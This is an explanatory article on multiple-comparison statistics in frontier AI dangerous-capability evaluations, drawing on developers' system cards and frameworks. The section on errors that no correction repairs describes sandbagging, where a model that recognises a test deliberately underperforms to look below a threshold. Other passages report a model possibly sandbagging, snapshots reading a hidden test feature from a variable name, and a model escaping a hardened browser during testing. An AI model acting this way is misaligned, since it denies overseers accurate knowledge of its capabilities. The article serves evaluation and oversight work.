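# Multiple comparisons when many capability thresholds are checked at every AI model release

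## How a threshold check works and why errors add up

Any test on noisy data can give a wrong answer, and the chance of getting at least one wrong answer grows with the number of tests. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. A researcher who tests twenty useless drugs, with a 5% false positive rate for each, should expect about one of them to appear to work.

AI developers have the same problem in their safety testing. Before releasing a new model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer systems or carry out AI research with little human help. They compare the results with danger levels they wrote down beforehand, and repeat the process for the next model. Each comparison uses a limited number of test tasks, so it can be wrong by chance.

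### What happens at a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, lists such frameworks published by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some frameworks require a listed set of safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold, while others have the developer reassess the risk with safeguards in place and use the result to decide about release.

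In November 2026, OpenAI determined that its new model Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol, a second model in the same release, does not. The decision appears in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its definition of High as "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) repeats the finding and adds that OpenAI increased its monitoring of the model and took steps to check its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends). He doubts that these measures would be enough if it really mattered. OpenAI had earlier judged all three of its GPT-5.6 models to be below the same threshold, so it has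 now checked at least five model versions against it, and one of those five met it.

Each of those five was a check: one comparison of one model version with one capability threshold.

### From a score to a decision

Policy documents define thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as those involving weapons or hacking, in words, so a standard error can't be computed for them directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind turn a threshold into something measurable. They choose a suite of tasks that stands in for the dangerous ability, then map the threshold to a score on that suite.

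Suppose the suite has 400 tasks, and the developer has set the threshold at solving half of all tasks of this kind. The model solves 220 of the 400, or 55%. The developer has to decide from this result whether the model has crossed the threshold.

The 55% is only an estimate. The developer wants to know the share of all possible tasks of this kind that the model would solve, and the 400 are a sample of those. A different 400 might have given 53% or 58%. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically are from the true value. For independent tasks with a pass or fail result, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is about 2.5 percentage points. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) scored the small open model Mistral-7B-v0.1 on 1,497 questions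 from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It got 29.1% right, with a standard error of 1.17 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so nearly four times as many questions gave about half the error.

The tester now picks a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and asks whether the score is enough to reject it. Here the null hypothesis is that the model is at or below the threshold. A score of 55% is two standard errors above the 50% line. If the model's true ability were exactly 50%, a score at least that high would occur about 2.3% of the time. That figure is the p-value. The tester has chosen a 5% error rate (written α), which means rejecting the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 5%, so the tester declares the threshold crossed. If the model had scored 53%, the p-value would have been about 11.5%, and the tester would not have declared the threshold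 crossed.

The tester can make the same decision using a one-sided confidence bound, which is often easier to read. A p-value below 5% means that the score is more than 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the score therefore gives a lower bound that the true ability exceeds with 95% confidence. A score of 55% gives a bound of 50.9%, just above the threshold. A score of 53% gives a bound of 48.9%, which is below the threshold, so the crossing remains unproven.

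Failing to show that a model has crossed a threshold does not show that it is below the threshold. A model that scored 53% could easily have a true ability of 55%, and the test above does not rule that out. That test is an alarm test, in which evaluators assume the model is below the threshold unless the evidence shows a crossing. Ruling out a crossing takes a clearing test, in which they assume the model has crossed unless the evidence shows it has not.

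A threshold check can go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the developer declares a threshold crossed when the model is below it, which leads to safeguards, delay and restrictions that the model did not need. In a missed crossing, the developer treats a model as below a threshold it has crossed and releases it without protections that the developer's own policy requires.

In an alarm test, the 5% limit applies only to false alarms. The rate of missed crossings depends on the test's power, the probability that it rejects its presumption when that presumption is false. If a model's true ability is 2.5 standard errors above the threshold (56.25% in the example above), its score will land above the 1.645 cut-off about 80% of the time, so the test will miss the crossing about 20% of the time. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the standard error, which would put the same model five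 standard errors above the threshold and make a miss very unlikely.

Rare behaviour is harder to catch. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts researchers need when they try to provoke harmful output. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts before the chance of seeing no harmful answers falls below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 3,000 prompts.

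Real decisions are less mechanical than this. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which experts weigh several kinds of test together, and says only that the results "may include" error margins or confidence intervals. Noisy scores can still mislead these experts, but nobody can say whether their error rate is 5% or 15%. The arithmetic below therefore applies only to a testing programme that has written down its decision rule.

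### Eight thresholds, six releases

A hypothetical developer has eight capability thresholds, with two levels in each of four areas of danger. It releases six models a year and runs an alarm test at a 5% error rate for every threshold at every release, which makes eight checks per release and 48 per year. The eight tests use different tasks and scales, but measuring each result in standard errors from its threshold makes them comparable. A model at 0 is exactly at the threshold, and a "clearly crossed" model is at +2.5.

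Now put a model exactly on the line for all eight thresholds, and count a declared crossing there as a false alarm (think of the model as a hair below). One check avoids a false alarm with probability 1 − α, or 95%. If the checks are independent, the probability that all m of them avoid one is 95% multiplied by itself m times. The probability of at least one false alarm is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − α)^m

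With m = 8, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. With m = 48, it is 1 − 0.95^48, or 91%. In this situation, a developer that holds each check to a 5% error rate would raise a false alarm at about one release in three and would very likely raise at least one within the year. It would average 0.4 false alarms per release and 2.4 per year.

A family is a set of checks whose errors statisticians want to control together, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one wrong rejection in that set. The 34% is this rate when the family is all the checks at one release, and the 91% is the rate when the family is all the checks in a year.

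Both figures depend on assumptions, most of all about where the model sits relative to the thresholds. A model well below a threshold is unlikely to set off the alarm by chance, as this table shows for a model at the same distance below every threshold.

| True position of the model | False alarm, one check | At least one in 8 checks | At least one in 48 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the threshold | 5% | 34% | 91% |
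| 0.5 standard errors below | 1.6% | 12% | 54% |
| 1 standard error below | 0.4% | 3% | 18% |
| 2 standard errors below | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The risk of a false alarm nearly disappears when a model is two standard errors below a threshold. The total risk therefore depends mainly on how many thresholds the model is close to, and a developer with fifty thresholds has little to worry about from false alarms if the model is far below all of them.

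No model can be exactly at all eight thresholds in this example, because each area has a lower and a higher level, and a model exactly at the lower one is by definition short of the higher. In a more believable bad case, the model is exactly at one threshold in each of the four areas and far from the other. Only four checks then matter per release, and the figures fall from 34% to 19% for a release and from 91% to 71% for a year. The higher figures are worst cases, but they are still useful for design because the developer doesn't know before testing how close the model is to each threshold.

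### When the checks share their luck

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, which they may not be. If errors tend to go the same way across tests, more releases will have no false alarms, but those that have any will tend to have several.

If every pair among the eight test results had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm at a release would fall from 34% to about 22%. With perfect correlation, the eight checks would amount to a single check, and the chance would be 5%. The average would remain 0.4 false alarms per release in both cases. However the results depend on one another, the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed 40%, the sum of the separate error rates.

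Mandujano Reyes measured this effect in a simulation. He created four fictional language models of equal ability, had them answer the same 400 questions, and compared every pair, which required six tests, each with a 5% error rate. He repeated this 2,000 times. The simulation produced at least one false claim of a difference 19.2% of the time, give or take about a point, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% among the six tests, the rate fell to 4.2%.

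The error rate is 19.2% rather than 26.5% because the comparisons overlap. Model A's score is used in the comparisons with both B and C, so one lucky run by A can produce two false claims at once. He therefore warns against using the independence formula to check whether a simulated error rate looks right. Correlation doesn't remove the problem either, since 19.2% is still nearly four times the nominal 5% rate.

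The same inflation appeared on a smaller scale in real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models of similar strength on the 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives fifteen pairs. Five pairs differed significantly before he corrected for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was so close to the cut-off that it was not significant under a different, equally defensible method.

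The 19.2% does not carry straight over to threshold checks. His tests compare models with each other, which builds in overlap, while a threshold check compares one model with a fixed line. For threshold checks, the question is whether the errors in the eight scores are correlated, not whether the abilities are. A model that is good at biology is probably also good at hacking, but if the biology and hacking tasks are separate samples, the sampling error in one score is unrelated to the sampling error in the other. Independence may therefore be close to the truth for thresholds in different areas. It is a less safe assumption for two levels within one area if both rely on the same tasks. The GPT-6.2 system card lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, which at least reduces the overlap.

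Errors are often correlated across successive releases because developers reuse tests. If a set of 400 tasks happens to be a little too easy, it is too easy for every model tested on it. This shared error cancels out when a tester compares two models on the same tasks, but not when the tester compares each model with a fixed score (unless that score came from human experts who did the same tasks). So the 91% probably overstates the chance of at least one false alarm in a year for a developer with a fixed test set, but such a developer may get the same false alarm at release after release.

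### Is the 5% really 5%?

The discussion so far assumes that the error rate of a single check is correct. That rate depends on an accurate standard error, and the simple formula for the standard error fails when tasks come in groups, such as ten questions about one text or several tasks built on one laboratory protocol. A model that understands the protocol tends to get the whole group right, so the test provides less information than its number of tasks suggests.

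Mandujano Reyes simulated this too, with 250 groups of 8 to 24 questions. The correct standard error was on average 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times the naive one, depending on the setting. The ratio was largest where questions in a group were most alike. Even when the ratio is 1.4, a tester who uses the naive figure believes the cut-off is 1.645 standard errors above the threshold when it is really about 1.2. The false alarm rate of one check is then 12%, and the chance of at least one false alarm over eight independent checks on models exactly at the threshold rises from 34% to 64%. Testers need to fix the standard errors before dividing an error rate among the checks, because dividing does little good if the rate is wrong.

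### Misses add up too

Missed crossings add up across checks in the same way as false alarms. Suppose a new model has clearly crossed three of the eight thresholds and sits at +2.5 on each, where each check has about 80% power. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three detect the crossing is about 52%, so the developer overlooks at least one real crossing almost half the time. If the model had clearly crossed all eight, the chance of overlooking at least one would be about 83%.

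### Errors that no correction repairs

All of these are sampling errors. They arise by chance even when the tasks are a fair sample and the model does its best. Kaur treats a large enough sample as one of several requirements. The test tasks must also resemble what the model will meet in real use, and a good result must reflect a general property of the model instead of familiarity with those tasks. A score on a biology quiz with 10,000 questions has a tiny standard error but may still be very weak evidence about whether a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. The statistical methods for multiple comparisons assume that the score measures the right thing.

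They also assume that the model performs as well as it can. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and a model might then deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model clearly past the threshold, at +2.5, underperforms just enough to look as if it were exactly on it. The alarm test then catches it 5% of the time instead of 80%. Adding more tasks does not help, because a larger sample only measures the reduced performance more precisely.

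OpenAI reported that a current release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz noted that its scores on the High-level biological tests had slipped slightly and raised the possibility of sandbagging. The drop might equally be noise or a real loss of ability. A standard error helps to judge whether noise alone could explain it, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the model lacks the ability or is not showing it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether low scores come from refusals or deliberate underperformance, varying the prompts over repeated runs, and comparing the results of different kinds of assessment on the same model.

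## Counting the checks made at a release

The formula for the chance of at least one false alarm uses m, the number of checks. In the running example, m is assumed to be 8. For a real release, someone has to count the checks in the developer's documents, and the total depends on what they decide to count.

### From thresholds to scores

The count starts with the number of thresholds, which is the number of areas multiplied by the number of levels in each. But evaluators usually run several tests for each threshold, and they may run them on several snapshots (versions of the model saved during training) and under several settings, such as with and without web search.

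Suppose the developer in the running example uses four tests per threshold, three snapshots and two settings. It then has 8 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 192 scores at each release, and 1,152 in a year, but makes only eight determinations per release. If it chooses one snapshot and one setting beforehand and averages the four tests, each threshold has one chance of a false alarm and m is still 8. If one score above its cut-off is enough to declare a crossing, m is 192, although scores from the same tasks will have much of their chance error in common.

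OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that came out two months before GPT-6.2. Its biological area has two checks. The High threshold concerns help for novices in creating known threats, and the Critical threshold concerns help for experts in creating new ones. OpenAI ran four tests for High:

| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
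|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge, so it counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on ability. Astra was above the cut-off on three of the four tests when scored this way, but on only two without this adjustment. The difference came from the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra refused many questions. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology questions, instead left refused questions out when it scored a pre-release version of Astra, which got 57.8% on its virology test. A full list of checks therefore has to include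 how evaluators score refusals.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction and design, and reported results from two older ones for the last time. Astra fell short of the cut-off on all six. That makes two checks, ten tests and at least 18 published scores for one area.

### The count for three developers

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers four threat models, which describe ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. CB-1 is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 is the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. The other two, both about autonomy, are misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research. Six automated tests relate to CB-1 and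 CB-2, with ten cut-offs in total because some tests have more than one level or kind of score. Anthropic covers cyberattacks separately.

In September, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It kept the same threat models and six tests but added expert panels, which it had left out for Opus 5, saying that Opus 5 did not push the frontier of ability. So the number of tests at a release can depend on what the developer already believes about the model.

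Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has seven thresholds. Five are "critical capability levels": one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, and two for AI research. The other two are "tracked" levels for less severe risks, one concerning weapons and the other a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, argues that Google should draw a clearer line between the tracked and critical levels for weapons. If evaluators can't tell those levels apart, testing for both is closer to one check than two.

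Google DeepMind also does not run a full assessment for every release. It runs one before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another for a later version only if that version's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety reasoning. Six releases in a year could therefore involve anywhere from one to six full rounds of checks.

| Developer and document | Thresholds | Tests | Result |
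|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 4 threat models | 6 automated biological tests with 10 cut-offs; AI research tasks for comparison only | Treats CB-1 as reached; finds CB-2 and automated research not reached; first autonomy model applies |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 4 threat models | The same 6 tests and 10 cut-offs; expert panels; an internal research test with an 85% mark | Same as for Opus 5 |
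| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1, April 2026, applied to Gemini 4 Argon | 7 (5 critical, 2 tracked) | The framework sets no number | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching 3 of the 7 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 (3 areas, 2 levels each) | 10 biological tests with one cut-off each; 6 automated cyber benchmarks; expert-led cyber tests | Critical in cyber; High in biology; below High in AI self-improvement |

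The developers have four, six and seven thresholds, so the running example's eight is about right. Their test counts are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's result comes from its 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Mowshowitz reviewed.

### How scores become a determination

All three developers leave room for judgment when they turn scores into a determination. OpenAI calls its biological cut-offs "indicative". Based on three of four tests, it concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

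OpenAI's policy rates a model Critical for cyberattack if it meets either of two conditions. One is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. By September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why, though OpenAI names no score that would have settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones. Experts also watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system.

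Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its models cross the CB-1 threshold, and treats them as if they do. It relies mostly on experts to judge CB-2. Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one cut-off on both automated CB-2 tests, but the experts found that it rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made errors that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

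Anthropic's threshold for AI research also has two conditions, either of which is enough: the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The most important evidence is that Anthropic's staff used the model in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic had earlier used a suite of research tasks to rule the threshold out. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of those tasks, so Anthropic stopped relying on the suite and did not run it for Mythos 5.1.

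Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to trigger a closer look. It acknowledges in its framework that assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The critical levels are also uncertain, because Google DeepMind defines most of them by the harm it would expect, and it called such estimates "highly uncertain" in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

### What an outsider cannot compute

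Anthropic's biological and AI research assessments, OpenAI's biological assessment and Google DeepMind's framework contain no error rate for a determination and no correction for the number of tests. The cards give 95% confidence intervals for some individual scores. For example, Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on its general capability index, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. But Anthropic has set no capability threshold on that index, so the interval does not give the chance of a wrong determination.

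Outsiders can estimate the uncertainty in Astra's 45.4% score on ProtocolQA. The test has 108 questions, so if the questions are independent, the standard error is at most about 4.8 points. The score is then roughly 1.8 standard errors below the 54% cut-off. The cut-off is also an estimate. OpenAI took it from the 80th percentile of only 19 scientists, and a different 19 might have put it several points higher or lower.

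Outsiders cannot compute the chance that OpenAI would call a model High when it isn't. They would need to know what OpenAI would have concluded if one or two tests had been above the cut-off instead of three, how many snapshots and settings it tried, and how often a model just short of High exceeds each cut-off. Without these facts, they cannot calculate a family-wise error rate or the assessment's power, or correct the published results afterwards.

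Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, made a broader criticism in *AI Companies' Eval Reports Mostly Don't Support Their Claims* (June 2025). He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results, some of them strong, but usually did not explain why those results meant that a model was safe. This is still partly true of the 2026 documents. Readers can find the cut-offs for most of the biological tests and learn where they came from, but they can't find a rule that leads from the cut-offs to the determination.

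The developers give reasons for working this way, though not as a reply to him. Google DeepMind argues that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient, because short, well-defined tasks may not capture how useful a model is in real research. Anthropic also argues that the exact determination matters less once the safeguards for a threshold are already in place. That last argument works for CB-1, where the safeguards are on. It is weaker for a threshold that the developer has declared not crossed, because that determination is what allows it to go without the stronger safeguards. (Anthropic did expand its biological safeguards for Mythos 5.1 anyway.)

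Mowshowitz was similarly frustrated by the Gemini 4 Argon report, which often gave scores he had no way to interpret. He thinks overall judgments of this kind work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. So far he has found the three companies' practical decisions reasonable.

### Any test, every test or a single test

An evaluator with four scores and one threshold needs a rule for combining the scores. The psychologist Mark Rubin sets out the options in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (2021), where alpha (α) is the error rate allowed for one test. He distinguishes three kinds of claim.

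Some claims, such as "The model exceeds expert level on at least one of these four tests", succeed if any one of several tests succeeds. Rubin holds that the evaluator should correct for the number of tests when making such a claim, for instance with the Bonferroni method.

Other claims, such as "the model exceeds expert level on all four", need every test to succeed. Rubin sees no need for a correction here. Even if the model is well above the cut-off on three tests and exactly at it on the fourth, the chance of wrongly making the claim is only 5%.

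Each of the remaining claims, such as "the model exceeds expert level in virology troubleshooting", rests on a single test. Rubin argues that such a claim needs no correction, however many other tests the evaluator ran, because the claim does not depend on their results.

The table applies these rules, and the rules in between, to a threshold with four independent tests. Each test has a 5% false alarm rate for a model exactly at its cut-off and 80% power for a model clearly past it.

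| Tests above the cut-off needed to declare a crossing | False alarm, model at all four cut-offs | Missed crossing, model clearly past all four |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 ("any") | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.05% | 18% |
| 4 of 4 ("all") | 0.0006% | 59% |

The "any" rule nearly quadruples the false alarm rate of a single test, and the "all" rule nearly triples a single test's 20% miss rate. Requiring two of the four produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single test. The rules would differ less if the four tests' errors were somewhat correlated.

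OpenAI's Astra scored above the cut-off for High on three tests, which makes it High under an "any" rule but not under an "all" rule. It scored above the cut-off for Critical on none of the four current tests, so it is not Critical under either rule. OpenAI has not published its rule, so readers don't know what it would do if a model scored above the cut-off on one test out of four.

Anthropic's method for CB-2 is closer to an "all" rule. Anthropic describes the automated tests as "necessary but insufficient", so a model has to do well on them and also convince the experts. If the tests and the experts each had an independent 80% chance of recognising a true crossing, both would recognise it only 64% of the time. Expert ratings are also noisy. Two of the chemists who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0, the lowest possible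 score.

A single threshold can also involve more than one check. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and Anthropic's AI research threshold each have two conditions, and meeting either one is enough to cross the threshold. If evaluators tested each condition separately at a 5% error rate, a model exactly at both limits would cause a false alarm about 10% of the time.

### Choosing the family

Rubin's distinction also helps with the choice of family. The checks that belong together are those whose errors lead to the same decision.

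If the decision is whether to switch on the safeguards for one threshold, the family is the set of tests for that threshold. The team that decides on biological safeguards does not need to know how many cyber tests its colleagues ran. For this decision, each threshold is a separate claim, so Rubin's argument against correcting across thresholds applies.

Treating the checks in one area as a family suits decisions that cover several levels at once, such as how to secure a model against both novice and expert misuse in biology. It also suits cases where both levels use the same tests, because one flawed test could affect both determinations.

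When one alarm can delay the whole release, the family is all the checks made at that release. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks after finding that the model might be Critical in one area. If a developer with eight thresholds wants to know how often false alarms will delay its releases, it needs the chance of at least one false alarm across all eight, which was 34% in the worst case of the running example.

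A year's checks are the right family for judging the whole testing programme, as when a board or regulator might ask how many false alarms and missed crossings to expect before the next review. The yearly figure is less useful for judging an individual release, because a false alarm in March is not evidence of whether a model checked in October has crossed a threshold.

A government that wants to know whether any available model has crossed a threshold has to consider all developers together. Five developers like the one in the example would make 240 checks a year and, in the worst case, average 12 false alarms, a rate no single company can control. Developers also use different cut-offs. Anthropic and OpenAI both use SecureBio's virology test, but Anthropic considers a score notable from 22.1%, the experts' average, while OpenAI's cut-off is 31%, so a score of 27% would reach only Anthropic's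 cut-off.

To keep the same error rate over a larger family of checks, evaluators must require stronger evidence from each one. In alarm tests, this means fewer false alarms but more missed crossings, so a larger family is not automatically more careful. A developer that wanted fewer alarms could choose the largest family it could defend and describe the choice as rigorous.

The most useful approach is probably to report a rate for each threshold, because safeguards depend on it, and a rate for the release as a whole, because delay depends on it.

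### Fixing the list before the results

All of these error rates assume that the evaluators chose their tests, cut-offs, combining rule and family before they saw any scores. Suppose a team runs the four tests in the table above, sees the scores, and then keeps whichever test seems most relevant. If its judgment tends to favour the lowest score, the team is in effect using the "all" rule, and it will miss 59% of clear crossings while believing that it misses 20%. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people easily think of reasons why an unwelcome result came from a bad test.

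Developers change their tests, often for good reasons. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four biological High tests because models may have reached the top of what those tests can measure. Astra was above the cut-off on three of the four, including both of these, so without them it would have been above on one of two. OpenAI had already raised the problem in its card for GPT-5.6, so it did not invent the reason to suit Astra. It also began replacing its older Critical tests before it tested Astra, and it published the old results alongside the new ones so readers can see whether the change affected the outcome.

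OpenAI does not state whether it set the cut-offs for its new Critical tests before it saw Astra's scores. Most of the scores are far enough from the cut-offs that this does not matter much. On a test of predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, for example, Astra's best score was 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75. The closest result was 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600, on a test of virus shells used in gene therapy, where a different cut-off could have changed the outcome.

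Anthropic changed the definition of "high concern" for one of its tests between its two cards. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. In July, "high concern" meant evading every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it meant meeting all the test's criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. For a model with an independent 30% chance of success on each pathogen, the probability of reaching "high concern" would fall from 97% to less than one in 100,000. Anthropic does not mention the change where it gives the new definition. The practical effect is probably small, because Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 anyway and plans to drop the test. Thresholds themselves can also be made harder to reach. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had done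 this to CB-2 while calling the change a clarification.

Anthropic handled another of its tests, on designing RNA sequences, better. It reported new measures that separated recent models more clearly, but kept its cut-offs on the original measures so that results would stay comparable with earlier cards.

A usable list would be dated before the first scores. It would name the thresholds, the tests and cut-offs for each, the snapshots and settings, the scoring of refusals, the rule for combining tests, and the family and its error rate. It would also need a rule for removing a faulty test. OpenAI found that some snapshots had inferred a hidden feature of one biological test from a variable name in the test environment. That is a good reason to drop a test, whatever the scores. Evaluators who remove a test after seeing results can publish the determination with and without it.

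A fixed list of checks should not stop a developer from acting on something unexpected. During OpenAI's benchmark of 20 recent software flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. No cut-off written in advance would have covered that, and OpenAI was right to take it seriously. Evaluators can report such a finding separately as unplanned evidence, without an error rate, and add a test for it to the list for the next release.

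## Choosing whether to prove a crossing or rule one out

After a developer fixes its list of checks, it still has to decide what to do when a score is too close to the threshold to call. In that case, a developer using an alarm test leaves the extra safeguards off, while one using a clearing test puts them on.

### Opposite decisions from one score

Let θ be the model's true ability, c the threshold, x the score and s the standard error. At a 5% error rate, the two tests look like this:

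| Test | Presumption | The developer rejects it when | Mistake with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | θ ≤ c | x − 1.645s > c | False alarm |
| Clearing | θ ≥ c | x + 1.645s < c | Missed crossing |

The 400-task suite from the first example has a threshold of 50% and a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a score must be above 54.1% to prove a crossing with the alarm test and below 45.9% to rule one out with the clearing test. If a model scores 48%, a developer using the alarm test has no proof of a crossing and releases the model without the safeguards, while a developer using the clearing test can't rule a crossing out and adds them. The two tests lead to different decisions at every score between 45.9% and 54.1%.

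The range is wider for smaller tests. It runs from 41.8% to 58.2% with 100 tasks, and from 47.9% to 52.1% with 1,600. If a model's true ability is 55%, an alarm test will miss the crossing about 74% of the time with 100 tasks, 36% with 400 and 1% with 1,600. A clearing test will wrongly rule the crossing out less than 1% of the time at all three sizes. A developer can therefore avoid safeguards by running a small test if it relies on alarm tests, but has to pay for a larger one if it relies on clearing tests.

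The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the same choice when it tested whether wastewater is toxic. Testers traditionally presumed that a sample was not toxic, according to EPA's *Module 6* (2024), part of a training course. EPA's *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) reversed this presumption, so alpha became the rate of false negatives, meaning toxic samples that pass. A conference paper, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk*, objects that more harmless samples will fail if regulators presume that every sample is toxic until someone proves otherwise. That is true, because with the same amount of data, regulators can let fewer toxic samples through only by failing more harmless ones.

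AI developers sometimes reason as if running clearing tests. OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and Anthropic treats its models as having reached CB-1 because it can't be sure that they haven't. But when OpenAI compares a biology score directly with an indicative cut-off, it leaves no margin for error in either direction. A model whose true ability is exactly at the cut-off will be misclassified about half the time.

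### What a correction protects

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the developer's presumption harder to reject. If the developer presumes that a model has not crossed a threshold, the correction reduces false alarms but makes real crossings easier to miss. If the developer presumes that it has, the correction reduces missed crossings but makes safe models harder to clear.

In the running example, a Bonferroni correction lowers the allowed error rate for each check to 0.625% and moves the cut-off from 1.645 to about 2.5 standard errors from the threshold. The table shows the effect on a single check. Positions are in standard errors from the threshold, with plus signs for models that have crossed it.

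| Test and error rate per check | Missed crossing, model at +1 | Missed crossing, model at +2.5 | Needless safeguards, model at −1 | Needless safeguards, model at −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, 5% | 74% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| Alarm, 0.625% | 93% | 50% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| Clearing, 5% | 0.4% | 0.002% | 74% | 20% |
| Clearing, 0.625% | 0.02% | under 0.001% | 93% | 50% |

Correcting alarm tests for multiple comparisons makes them less cautious, because it raises from a fifth to a half the chance that a developer lets through a model that has clearly crossed a threshold.

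The choice of error rate can change the outcome in practice. Astra's score on ProtocolQA was roughly 1.8 standard errors below the cut-off, if the cut-off is treated as exact. That is just enough to pass a clearing test at 5%, which requires 1.645 standard errors, but not a test corrected for multiple comparisons, which requires about 2.5.

### When every threshold must be ruled out

Suppose a developer releases a model without extra safeguards only if clearing tests rule out all eight crossings, and otherwise applies the full set of safeguards. This rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The developer can run each test at the full 5% level, and the chance of wrongly releasing the model without the safeguards is still at most 5%.

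The developer can release the model without safeguards only if all eight tests rule out a crossing. If the model has crossed a threshold, this requires the test for that threshold to wrongly rule out a crossing. That test makes this error at most 5% of the time, so the developer wrongly releases the model at most 5% of the time. If the model has crossed no threshold, releasing it without safeguards is not an error.

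Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The presumption is a union because it is true if the model has crossed at least one threshold. Rejecting it therefore requires every test to succeed, which is the intersection.

The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the 5% limit holds even if all eight use the same tasks. The 34% from the running example doesn't apply here, because luck on the other seven tests cannot cause a wrong release by itself. If the model has crossed more than one threshold, a wrong release is usually even less likely. A model exactly on two thresholds would get past two independent tests only 0.25% of the time.

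Drug regulators use the same reasoning. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a migraine drug that has to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The company must succeed on both, so it doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. If a burn treatment could instead win approval for either faster healing or less scarring, the FDA requires the company to control the combined error rate.

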